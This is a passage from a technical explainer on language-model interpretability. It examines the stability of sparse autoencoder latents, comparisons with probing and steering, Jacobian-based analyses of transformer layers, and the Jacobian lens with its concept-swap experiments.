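The unstable latents span a similar space from one SAE to the next, so they are not just noise. This resembles the artificial example with 20 features in a plane, but the real space is much larger, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the stream's width, compared with 80% for the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that crowding within a shared subspace may not explain every unstable latent.

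Stability is weaker evidence than it may seem. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45°, so two "matching" latents can be quite different. And if a sparsity rule systematically favours a wrong dictionary, such as the absorbing dictionary for "lion", every run can find that same dictionary.

### Comparisons with simple probes

If SAEs find the concepts that a model uses, their latents should help detect concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They took Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text, selected the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose averages differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those latents. The baselines used the activations directly and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

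The best method for each task was chosen on separate validation data rather than by test score, once from the baselines alone and once from the baselines and SAE probes together. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. Including them gave no average improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. When the training data contained wrong labels, an SAE probe did no better on average than logistic regression.

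Two cases show how SAE probes can mislead. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, where AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, so the latent was much narrower than its label suggested. In the second case, earlier work reported that SAEs beat baselines when a probe uses the whole text. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised the SAEs' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. The win rate fell to 8.7% against a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to.

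Other groups have reported better results for SAE classifiers. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that the findings need not conflict, because the studies use different latents, classifiers, baselines and ways of combining tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues did find some practical uses for SAEs. A latent for ungrammatical text led them to suspect that many labels in a well-known grammar dataset were wrong, although logistic regression later pointed to the same errors.

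These comparisons are better evidence of how useful SAEs are than of whether their latents are real. A probe trained on labelled activations can adjust its direction to the task, whereas the SAE's directions are fixed beforehand. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a model's true features might give only a small advantage. A good probing score is also weak evidence that latents are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs in which some components kept their random starting values during training. The accuracy of their best single latent was only 0.001 to 0.07 below that of fully trained SAEs. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

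### The dispute over steering

Steering tests whether changing a latent has the effect expected from its label. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Potts and others, a model follows ordinary instructions while a researcher steers it towards a concept. Another language model grades the answers for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. SAEs performed worse than simple baselines, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

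Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that *AxBench* used poorly labelled latents. They labelled the latents of Gemma 2 9B with the topic tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They discarded latents with little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best latent-tag matches for each forum. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent separately, while *AxBench* had used one strength for all. On several forums, the SAEs then scored about as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices, had scored in *AxBench*. They still scored below prompting.

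The reply shows that SAEs contain better steering directions than *AxBench* had found, but its SAE scores are not directly comparable with the LoRA score. The LoRA score comes from the benchmark's own concepts, whereas the SAE scores come from common topics chosen because a latent matched them well. These topics were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Easier topics do not explain the whole improvement, though, because the gap between SAEs and prompting in including the concept nearly closed. The method also needs labelled data, so it gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, their ability to find concepts nobody thought to look for. The reply concerns only steering, so it does not change the probing results.

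Potts, a linguist at Stanford, also objects to sparse coding more generally. Stricter sparsity makes latents look more interpretable but worsens the reconstruction, so the most readable dictionary may be the least faithful. Even a perfect reconstruction would not identify the true features. If a concept is missing from the dictionary, a researcher cannot tell whether the model lacks it or the SAE missed it. Language models usually label the latents, and whatever guarantees the reconstruction offers do not cover those labels. Potts thinks the field adopted SAEs in 2024 before anyone had properly compared them with the alternatives.

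The stability results partly address this. Half of the latents in the main GPT-2 experiment reappeared almost every time, so the dictionary is far from arbitrary, even if it is not unique. Sun and colleagues also showed that dense latents, which look like a failure of training, reflect something in the model. Neither result addresses the objection about missing concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that SAEs do not solve every problem, and describe steering with them as controlled damage to the model. They recommend it for research, where a successful intervention can confirm a label. Potts favours methods that start from interventions, but grants that these can be flexible enough to find structure even in random networks.

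### From interpretable latents to superposition

Interpretable latents support the conclusion that a model stores features in superposition only if several further claims hold. Researchers often draw this conclusion, but the evidence for those claims varies.

Many latents respond to what their labels describe, but the "living room" latent turned out to detect an English phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues also found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Plausible labels are common even in SAEs trained on random networks, so they are weak evidence without further tests.

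The latents must also reflect the model's features and not just the SAE's sparsity rule. If a latent reappears across runs, that is good evidence that it depends on the activations, but absorption and splitting can be just as reproducible. Comparing SAEs of different sizes and sparsity rules is therefore more informative than repeating one design.

The model must use what the latent represents. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about a feature, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation, and a successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom. Steering is better evidence because it shows that the direction affects the output as expected. However, a direction that mixes several features could have the same effect, so steering does not show that the model treats the latent as a unit.

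Finally, the features must outnumber the dimensions and be recoverable despite their overlap. The size of an SAE's dictionary is no evidence for this, because the researcher chooses it. Reproducible latents are better evidence. In the GPT-2 experiment, about 8,500 stable latents shared 768 dimensions, or 11 per dimension. Superposition would produce this, but so could multidimensional features. Suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle in a plane. An SAE with 100 latents spread evenly around the circle would explain more than 99.9% of the variance with one latent active at a time. Each latent would be interpretable as a few days of the year. It would also count as stable, because another run would have a latent within 2° of it, even if that run placed its latents differently. Yet the model would have one two-dimensional feature in two dimensions and no superposition.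 Similarly, 384 such circles in separate planes, with 22 latents each, would account for about 8,500 stable latents.

Superposition remains the more natural explanation for latents with unrelated meanings, and nobody thinks GPT-2 consists of 384 circles. But the SAE results support superposition mainly in combination with the toy models, which show that training can produce it. A direct test would have to measure how accurately a decoder recovers each feature's strength, as the definition by Shi and colleagues requires. Researchers cannot measure this accuracy in a language model because they know the strengths of the latents but not those of the features.

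## What a Jacobian says about a network

A sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream at one layer, but it does not show what later layers do with the directions it finds. One way to study this is to compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a later vector changes when an earlier one changes slightly.

### The first-order formula

Fix a text, a layer and a position, and let h be the residual stream there. The rest of the network computes the last layer's stream at that position from h, and we call this function f. The Jacobian J of f at h has d rows and d columns. The entry in row i and column j is the derivative ∂f_i/∂h_j, the rate at which output coordinate i changes as input coordinate j increases. If δ is a small change to h, then

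f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + Jδ

Suppose d is 2 and f(h) = (h_1 h_2, h_1 + h_2). At h = (3, 1), the output is (3, 4) and the rows of the Jacobian are (1, 3) and (1, 1). For δ = (0.1, 0.2), the formula predicts a change of (0.7, 0.3), and the true change is (0.72, 0.3). For δ = (1, 2), which is ten times as large, it predicts (7, 3), but the true change is (9, 3), so the error is 2 instead of 0.02, a hundred times as large.

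Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, write the error as o(|δ|), meaning it becomes negligible relative to δ as δ shrinks to zero. This limit doesn't bound the error for a push of any particular size. They add that the formula is useful over a smaller range where f curves more strongly.

The same definition applies to any two vectors in the network. A single text therefore has many Jacobians, one for each choice of two layers and two positions.

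### How residual connections shape the Jacobian

A block computes an update g(h) and adds it to the stream, which becomes h + g(h). The derivative of h with respect to itself is the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If G is the Jacobian of g, the Jacobian of the whole step is I + G. For n blocks in a row, the chain rule multiplies these matrices, with the last block on the left:

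J = (I + G_n) … (I + G_2)(I + G_1)

Each G depends on the stream entering its block, so different texts give different matrices.

Suppose the stream is a single number and two blocks have derivatives of 0.5 and −0.4. The Jacobian is (1 + 0.5)(1 − 0.4) = 0.9. Multiplying out the brackets gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.2, with one term for each route a change can take: straight along the stream, through the first block only, through the second only, or through both. A model with 64 blocks has 2⁶⁴ such routes.

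This product describes how a change at one position affects that same position in later layers. It needs no terms for other positions, because later positions cannot influence earlier ones. To get the effect on a later position, we must also add the routes through attention.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobian of every layer in three language models on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. In Llama 3.1 8B, they divided the size of G by the size of the layer's Jacobian, I + G, measuring size as the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This ratio fell from 0.96 to 0.52 with depth, so the identity matters much more in late layers than in early ones.

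### Singular vectors and their ranking

To find the input changes that most affect the output, researchers often use the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian, J = UΣVᵀ. The columns v_i of V are perpendicular input directions, and the columns u_i of U are the matching output directions. Σ holds the singular values σ_i, from largest to smallest. To first order, a change of length 1 along v_i changes the output by σ_i along u_i. No change of length 1 has a larger first-order effect than v_1, and v_2 has the largest effect among directions perpendicular to v_1.

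The singular vectors of a Jacobian J are generally not features. Suppose later layers read one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), and write the two readings to separate output axes, so that these directions are the rows of J. The first right singular vector is about (0.89, 0.45), which lies halfway between the two features. A unit step along it raises both readings by 0.89, an output change of length 1.26. The second is about (0.45, −0.89), which raises one reading and lowers the other, an output change of length 0.63. Singular vectors must be orthogonal, and a d-by-d matrix has only d of them, so they cannot match a larger set of overlapping features.

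The ranking also depends on units. It compares changes of equal length, but activations may vary far more in some directions than in others. If activations in this example typically vary by 1 along the first direction and by 4 along the second, typical changes alter the output by 1.26 and 2.5, and the order reverses. Measuring activations in new coordinates z, with h = Sz, replaces J with JS, which generally has different singular vectors. Rotating the axes of the residual stream or rescaling all directions equally leaves the ranking unchanged, but stretching one direction relative to another can change it.

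The length of the output change can be misleading too. If the final stream is (3, 4), a change of (0.6, 0.8) lengthens it without changing its direction, and the final normalisation removes the change. A direction can therefore have a large singular value and no effect on the prediction.

Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers and calculated the effective rank of the product. Effective rank is exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is each squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values, so a matrix with n equal nonzero singular values has an effective rank of n. From the first layer to the last, the effective rank was 6.7 out of a possible 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. In OLMo 3 7B, it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so training causes much of the reduction in effective rank.

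Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the narrowing limits how many independent features can travel from the embedding to the output. The effective rank does not establish this limit, because the largest singular values dominate it. If one singular value were 100 and the other 4,095 were 1, the effective rank would be about 20, even though 4,095 directions passed through without shrinking. The Jacobian also describes only the effect of small changes, and replacing one word with another makes a large change to the embedding.

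### A zero derivative does not mean no effect

A neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1), where x is its reading of some feature, has a derivative of zero at x = 0 because its output stays at 0 until x exceeds 1. Raising x to 2 raises the output to 1. The Jacobian at x = 0 is therefore correct, but it does not show that the neuron never responds to the feature. A threshold that filters out interference has this form, so small derivatives are expected for features that are absent from a text. The same caution applies to the plateaus in the earlier perturbation experiments.

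The formula can also overestimate a change. At x = 2 the derivative is 1, so the formula predicts that lowering x by 2 will lower the output by 2. The output falls by only 1, because the neuron switches off halfway.

### A zero average can hide a consistent effect

Now let the output be a·b, where a is the strength of a feature and b depends on the context. Suppose b is +1 in sincere texts and −1 in ironic ones. The derivative with respect to a is b, so a unit change in a changes the output by 1 in every text, either up or down. If both kinds of text are equally common, the average derivative is zero. Averaging the squared derivatives instead gives 1, which preserves the size of the effect but discards its sign.

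Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, treat the general case. They average Jacobians over contexts and later positions, and express the average's effect on a direction as the product of three numbers. One is the typical size of the response in a single case, and the other two measure how well the responses agree across later positions and across contexts. In the example of a·b, the size is 1 and the agreement across contexts is 0. A direction that the averaged Jacobian ranks low may therefore have little effect anywhere, or large effects that cancel. The same ambiguity affects *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a method that divides the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B into "live" and "quiet" parts according to the singular values of an averaged Jacobian. The paper tries several cut-offs, from 768 to 1,792 live directions out of 2,304, but no cut-off can separate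 weak effects from cancelling ones.

Averaging can also distort the ranking when nothing cancels. Suppose the Jacobian in one context multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1, and the Jacobian in another context does the reverse. Their average multiplies both by 5.5, so the coordinates appear equally important, although one matters ten times as much as the other in each context. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the average's singular values all become equal when many contexts randomly shuffle the same set of values. They also computed 768 Jacobians in each of four language models, using 96 texts that ranged from poems to computer code, and found that the average's singular values and vectors could differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians.

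To test the effect of context, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences in which a key token sometimes inverts the meaning of the next observation. The averaged Jacobian ranked the hidden variables in the predicted order, with the frequently inverted ones lower. For a variable inverted half the time, an ideal predictor's agreement across contexts would be zero, but the trained networks' agreement was much higher. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to process information the same way regardless of context. If so, cancellation is less of a problem in practice than in the a·b example, but they studied it only in this toy task.

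Averaging is still appropriate for some questions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that, because averaging is linear, the averaged derivative of a token's score is the direction that raises the average score fastest. The Jacobian lens uses an average for a related reason, to separate what an activation generally makes a model likely to say from how the model uses it in one text.

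Yan and colleagues show that the averaged Jacobian of f equals the slope of the least-squares linear fit to f if the activations are normally distributed. For other distributions the two can differ, and they differ a lot for sparse features. Suppose x is 0 on 90% of tokens and 2 on the rest, and the output is again ReLU(x − 1). A line with slope 0.5 fits both cases perfectly, but the average derivative is only 0.1. If x were 2 on just 1% of tokens, the slope of the line would still be 0.5, but the average derivative would fall to 0.01.

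In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both the nonlinear error and the error from non-normal activations shrank towards the last layer. The total of the two errors is hard to interpret because it adds a squared error in the output to a squared error in the slope, which have different units. Ostrow and colleagues reject the normal approximation because transformer activations are known to have extreme outliers.

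### Rebuilding an output is not predicting a change

A ReLU network without biases has an unusual property. Each of its units either passes on a weighted sum of its inputs or outputs zero, so for a given x the whole network acts as a product of matrices. That product is the Jacobian, and therefore

f(x) = J(x)x

holds exactly, with no error term (except at the points where a unit is just switching, where the derivative does not exist). For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and x = (3, 1). The output is 2, the Jacobian is (1, −1), and their product with x is 3 − 1 = 2.

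J(x) changes with x, so the network is not linear, even though the equation looks linear. If x_1 falls by 5, J(x) predicts an output of −3, but the actual output is 0 because the unit switches off. The prediction is exact only while the same units stay active.

Language models contain other nonlinear steps, so their ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, constructs a "detached" Jacobian that does. It fixes the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and the nonlinear part of each activation function at their values for the given text, which leaves only multiplications by matrices and constants. Multiplying each input embedding by its matrix in this Jacobian and adding the products gives the final vector with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻³ at lower numerical precision. Golden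 tested this on six families of models.

For the activation function Swish, x·sigmoid(x), the detached slope can differ from the derivative even in sign. At x = −2, the sigmoid is 0.12 and the output is −0.24. The detached slope holds the sigmoid fixed, so it is 0.12, and multiplying it by −2 gives the output. The derivative is −0.09, because increasing x also increases the sigmoid. A small increase in x therefore lowers the output, while the detached slope predicts a rise. Normalisation has a similar problem. Doubling a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, but the detached version predicts that it will double.

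Golden states that the match holds only at the original input, not near it. An exact match is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because infinitely many matrices, including one of rank 1, map any given nonzero vector x to any given vector y. The detached Jacobian is interesting because it comes from the model's own weights, but there is more than one way to freeze a product of two factors that both depend on the input. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the detached Jacobian's main singular vectors correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side and "most", the model's prediction, on the output side. This breaks down one computation but doesn't show how the output would change if the text mentioned a different place.

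### Choosing a method for the question

Researchers have built several other tools from derivatives or from measured changes. The table compares them with the ones described so far.

| Method | What it computes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Local Jacobian | Derivatives at one activation | What would a slight change do in this text? |
| Averaged Jacobian | Mean of the local Jacobians over many texts | What would a slight change do on average? |
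| Detached Jacobian | Matrices left after freezing the nonlinear factors | How do the inputs add up to this output? |
| Relation map | An averaged Jacobian and a constant for one type of fact | Can a linear map stand in for the later layers on this type of fact? |
| Jacobian SAE | Two dictionaries with few strong derivatives between them | Can a few connections describe what a block computes? |
| Perturbation search | The push of a given size with the largest measured effect | Which change of this size matters most? |

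Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) used averaged Jacobians to build relation maps before the recent interest in such averages. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, they studied prompts such as "Miles Davis plays the", which the model should complete with "trumpet". They approximated the last-layer vector by Ws + b, where s is the subject's vector from a middle layer. For each relation, W is the mean Jacobian over eight example subjects and b is the mean of the corresponding constant terms.

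This approximation got the size of the changes wrong. Hernandez and colleagues found that W understated them, and suggest layer normalisation as the reason. A threshold could have the same effect, as in the example where the average derivative was 0.1 and the fitted slope 0.5. They therefore multiplied W by a constant β greater than 1. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, use a version that shows what β does:

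prediction = average over examples i of [f(s_i) + β J_i (s − s_i)]

The first term is the same for every subject. With β = 1 it tends to dominate, so the map's output is much the same for all subjects. A larger β increases the subject's effect on the output. Once researchers choose β based on its results, the map is a model fitted to finite differences between subjects rather than a pure derivative.

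Hernandez and colleagues tested the maps on new subjects, counting only facts the model answered correctly. For 48% of the 47 relations, the map's top answer matched the model's for most subjects. The maps also matched the model more often than a linear regression fitted to the same eight examples, so the derivatives contain information that the eight input-output pairs do not. The maps failed for some relations, such as companies and their chief executives, even though the model answered correctly. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) later found that W without a constant works nearly as well for relations between word forms.

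A map could predict the model's answers without describing what the model uses to produce them. Hernandez and colleagues therefore inverted the map to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". A full inverse divides by the singular values, so very small ones would require very large changes to the vector. They kept only the larger singular values, and report that such edits can control the model's answer.

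Rohweder and colleagues found that the map's agreement with OLMo-3-7B ranged from 7.5% for people's fathers to 87.5% for capital cities. They could partly predict this variation without using the relations, by applying averaged Jacobians from the prompt "{} is known for" to each subject and recording how high the model's answer to the actual question ranked in the result. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with the map's agreement at 0.74. Whether a fact is linearly decodable may therefore depend largely on how prominent it already is in the subject's vector.

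Jacobian SAEs apply derivatives to learned dictionaries. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one TopK SAE on the input of an MLP block and another on its output. The Jacobian of interest relates the latents of the first to those of the second. With 32,000 latents on each side, it would have about a billion entries per token, but only the entries between active latents can be nonzero, and with k = 32 there are at most 1,024 of these. The training loss is

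L = |x − x̂|² + |y − ŷ|² + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

where x and y are the block's input and output, and λ controls how strongly training pushes the derivatives towards zero. In Pythia-410m, a suitable λ gave far fewer large derivatives than ordinary SAEs at a small cost in reconstruction.

Trained models also had fewer large derivatives than copies with random weights, which Farnik and colleagues interpret as a sign of learned structure. However, they counted entries above fixed thresholds, and this count depends on scale. If training only multiplied an MLP's output by 0.1, an entry of 0.05 would become 0.005 and drop below a threshold of 0.01, although every output would still depend on the same inputs. Dividing the sum of the absolute entries by the square root of the sum of their squares would remove the effect of overall scale. But stretching the activations along a single feature would still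 change this ratio, so it also depends on the choice of units.

A perturbation search measures the effect of a push of fixed size R instead of using the derivative. It looks for the unit vector v that maximises |f(h + Rv) − f(h)|. Let f(x, y) = (0.5x, ReLU(3y − 3)) and start at (0, 0), where the Jacobian is nonzero only along x. For R = 0.1, x is also the best direction, but for R = 2 a push along y changes the output by 3, compared with 1 along x. MELBO, which supplied some of the candidate features in the error-correction experiments, is a search of this kind. It can find thresholds that the Jacobian misses, but the result depends on R, and a large push may take the activation outside the range the model normally produces.

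### Checks on a claim based on derivatives

A derivative is a poor guide to the effect of a large change, such as switching off a latent whose value is 2.5, unless the response is close to linear over that whole range. Farnik and colleagues tested for this linearity by lowering input latents, whose median value was 2.5, by 1. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs of latents, the size of the change in the output latent was close to the size of the derivative. This supports using derivatives for a single MLP block, but training had pushed most of them towards zero, so many of these pairs probably showed only that a weak connection stayed weak. The test also lowered latents that were already active, whereas activating an inactive one is more likely to cross a threshold.

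Anyone who can run the model can do a finite-difference test, which compares Jδ with the actual change in the later layers' output when h is replaced by h + δ. A convincing test uses several sizes of δ with both signs and gives the error relative to the actual change. Very small steps are unreliable at low numerical precision because rounding error can be as large as the effect. If a claim involves two features together, the test should change both at once, because testing a and b separately can miss the ab term.

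An averaged Jacobian should be tested on texts that were not used to compute the average or choose its settings. Rohweder and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the layer and β for each relation map using the same subjects on which they scored it, so their agreement figures may be too high. The test also needs a simple baseline. In their data on where people studied, the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always gave this answer would agree with the model 59% of the time. For interventions, it helps to know the share of texts in which the effect has the predicted sign, because an average near zero can result from weak effects or from opposing effects that cancel out.

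The treatment of normalisation can also change the result. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* merges the learned scale of the final normalisation into the unembedding matrix, which is harmless because the scaling is linear. Dividing by the vector's length is not linear. A derivative that stops before the division can include an effect of a direction that the division then removes, and one that holds the length fixed omits how a change to the vector alters its length.

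Freezing the attention weights similarly leaves out how a change affects where later positions get their information. For the Jacobian lens, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports qualitatively similar results with and without frozen attention. The patterns found with the lens are therefore unlikely to come from freezing attention, but a direction that acts mainly by redirecting attention would still need to be tested without freezing the weights.

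## The Jacobian lens and the J-space

An averaged Jacobian describes how small changes to the residual stream tend to affect the last layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), researchers at Anthropic used this matrix to build the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the tokens that a residual-stream activation makes the model more likely to produce, either next or later in the text.

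### From a Jacobian to a list of words

For a given layer ℓ, the method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a passage. For each source position t and each position t′ from t onwards, compute the Jacobian of the last-layer stream at t′ with respect to the layer-ℓ stream at t.
2. Average these matrices over source positions, target positions and passages:

   J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)

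3. To read an activation h, multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own final steps:

   lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

4. Sort the vocabulary by the resulting scores and look at the top few tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. The lens replaces all the layers after ℓ with a single matrix, so using it takes little compute once J_ℓ is known. Computing J_ℓ takes more, because it requires one backward pass through the network for each of the d output coordinates, for each passage. With d = 5,000, that is 5 million backward passes for 1,000 passages, although many of them can run at once.

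The rows of W_U J_ℓ are the J-lens vectors, one for each vocabulary token. The dot product of h with a token's J-lens vector gives that token's score before normalisation. Suppose that d is 2, "Mars" has the row (1, 0) in W_U and "red" has the row (0, 1). Suppose the later layers, on average, turn a stream (a, b) into (b, 0.5a). The J-lens vectors are then (0, 1) for "Mars" and (0.5, 0) for "red". The activation h = (0.2, 1) scores 1 for "Mars" and 0.1 for "red". Multiplying h directly by W_U would give 0.2 and 1, which reverses the order. Normalisation divides all the scores by the same vector length, so it does not affect the ranking.

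The model can write a concept along one direction and read it along another, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy". The J-lens comes from what later layers read, so its vector for a concept may differ from the direction along which the model writes it. Researchers still use J-lens vectors for both reading and writing.

### The J-space

The J-lens vectors form an overcomplete dictionary because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions. They may span the whole stream, in which case defining the J-space as their span would not distinguish it from the stream.

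Gurnee and colleagues instead define the J-space as the set of points that are a sum of at most k J-lens vectors with non-negative strengths. This set is not a linear subspace. For the earlier dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), with k = 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum (1, 1) or the point (−1, 0). For larger k, it is a union of k-dimensional cones, one for each choice of k tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and k = 25, there are about 6 × 10⁹⁹ cones.

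An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and its non-J-space component is the remainder. For h = (3, 1) and k = 1, the nearest point is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1). With k = 2, the J-space includes every point with two non-negative coordinates, so the remainder is zero. How much of an activation lies in the J-space therefore depends on k, a choice Gurnee and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. They usually set k to at most 25, about the number of J-lens vectors they found meaningfully active at once.

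Finding the nearest point exactly is the same hard search as finding the best sparse code for a known dictionary. In practice, gradient pursuit approximates it by adding vectors one at a time and adjusting their strengths. The resulting list of concepts usually contains fewer near-duplicates than a list of the tokens with the highest dot products, because once "spider" is in the sum, "spiders" explains little of what is left.

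The J-lens dictionary comes from the vocabulary and the model's derivatives, unlike a sparse autoencoder's. It has one entry per token, whether or not the model has a feature for that token. Gurnee and colleagues hypothesize that the J-lens vectors are a subset of the model's feature directions, but the decomposition works the same way even if this is false.

### Swapping two concepts

A researcher can test whether the model uses a concept by swapping it for another and checking whether the output changes to match. Suppose the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" are v_s = (1, 0, 0) and v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with a dot product of 0.6. The residual stream vector is h = (2, 0, 5), which equals 2v_s + 0v_t plus 5 units in an unrelated direction.

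The dot products of h with the two vectors are 2 and 1.2. Interference makes the second one nonzero. Trying to swap these readings by subtracting 0.8 of v_s and adding 0.8 of v_t gives (1.68, 0.64, 5). "Spider" still has the higher reading, at 1.68 against 1.52.

Gurnee and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating how much of each vector is needed to build the part of h that lies in their plane. If V is the matrix with columns v_s and v_t, and V† is its pseudoinverse, these amounts are

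c = V†h

which is (2, 0) here. The swap σ exchanges the two amounts, and the new activation is

h + V(σ(c) − c) = h − 2v_s + 2v_t = (1.2, 1.6, 5)

The readings are now 1.2 for "spider" and 2 for "ant", the reverse of before, and the third coordinate has not changed.

The method only corrects for overlap between the two chosen vectors. Suppose the stream also contains 1 of "web", written along (0, 0.6, 0.8). The method now computes amounts of 1.55 and 0.75, although the true amounts are still 2 and 0. The swap removes only the difference between the computed amounts, 0.8 of "spider", and leaves 1.2. In thousands of dimensions, most overlaps are much smaller than in this example, but related concepts may overlap considerably.

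In one test, the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-lens at intermediate layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the model's answer changed to 6 rather than to "ant".

They repeated this with 50 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate fact, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's top choice on 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

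These swaps could also succeed if the J-lens vector for "spider" overlapped with the one for "8", because swapping the animals would then swap the answers too. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, which is hard to explain if they worked through the answer alone. A poetry example supports the same conclusion. The model had completed a couplet with "coming fight", and swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the vector influenced more than the token it names.

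### Three lenses on one prompt

Researchers had ways to translate intermediate layers into words before the J-lens. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and W_U directly to an earlier layer's stream. It is the J-lens with J_ℓ replaced by the identity matrix, so it assumes that all layers represent concepts in the same directions. The tuned lens uses a matrix and a constant vector for each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

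Gurnee and colleagues compared all three on a prompt that required Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars before answering "red". The table shows the top token at different depths.

| Depth in the network | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 38% to 58% | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "red" | "color" |
| Above about 58% | "Mars", then "red" | "red" | "Mars", then "red" |
| Last few layers | "red" | "red" | "red" |

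The tuned lens gives the right answer from 38% of the depth onwards, so it predicts the output well but shows little of the intermediate steps. "Mars" appears in its readout at some layers, but not as the top-ranked token.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, explains this difference in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He treats the tuned lens as a form of linear regression that estimates what the last layer will contain from the stream's current contents. If a representation of Mars usually leads later layers to compute "red", the best estimate includes "red". A derivative instead measures what would happen if the representation of Mars were very slightly stronger on an arbitrary prompt. Such a small change doesn't trigger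 the later computation, so the readout mostly reflects what is already present.

A small example shows both effects. Let m be the strength of "Mars", which is 1 on the 1% of texts where Mars matters and 0 on the rest. The later layers pass m on as the final score for "Mars" and compute a score of ReLU(4m − 2) for "red". When m is 1, "red" scores 2 and "Mars" scores 1. A regression on m fits both scores perfectly, with slopes of 2 for "red" and 1 for "Mars", so it ranks "red" first. The average derivative of the "Mars" score is 1. The derivative of the "red" score is 4 on 1% of texts and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.04, and the J-lens ranks "Mars" first.

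Averaging the Jacobian over mostly unrelated texts removes the preference for "red". Using a small change is not enough, because on a text about Mars the neuron that computes "red" is already active, and the Jacobian for that text alone would favour "red" by 4 to 1. The averaging would also hide a concept that influences the model's words only through thresholds of this kind.

### How much better the J-lens is

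To compare the lenses more systematically, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts whose intermediate concepts were known and were single tokens. The sets covered facts that take two steps, associations, translation, arithmetic, rhymes and typos. A lens was counted as recovering a concept at rank k if the concept was among its top k tokens at any layer, and the overall score combined results across values of k.

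The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two-step facts and associations and a larger lead on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes. In these two sets, the readout position was a full stop or a line break, where the likely next token reveals little about the text's meaning.

The J-lens vectors also had larger effects on the output. On two-step facts, removing the residual stream's component along the intermediate concept's vector changed the output distribution about twice as much with J-lens vectors as with vectors from the other two lenses. Swaps succeeded more often with J-lens vectors in all three Claude models.

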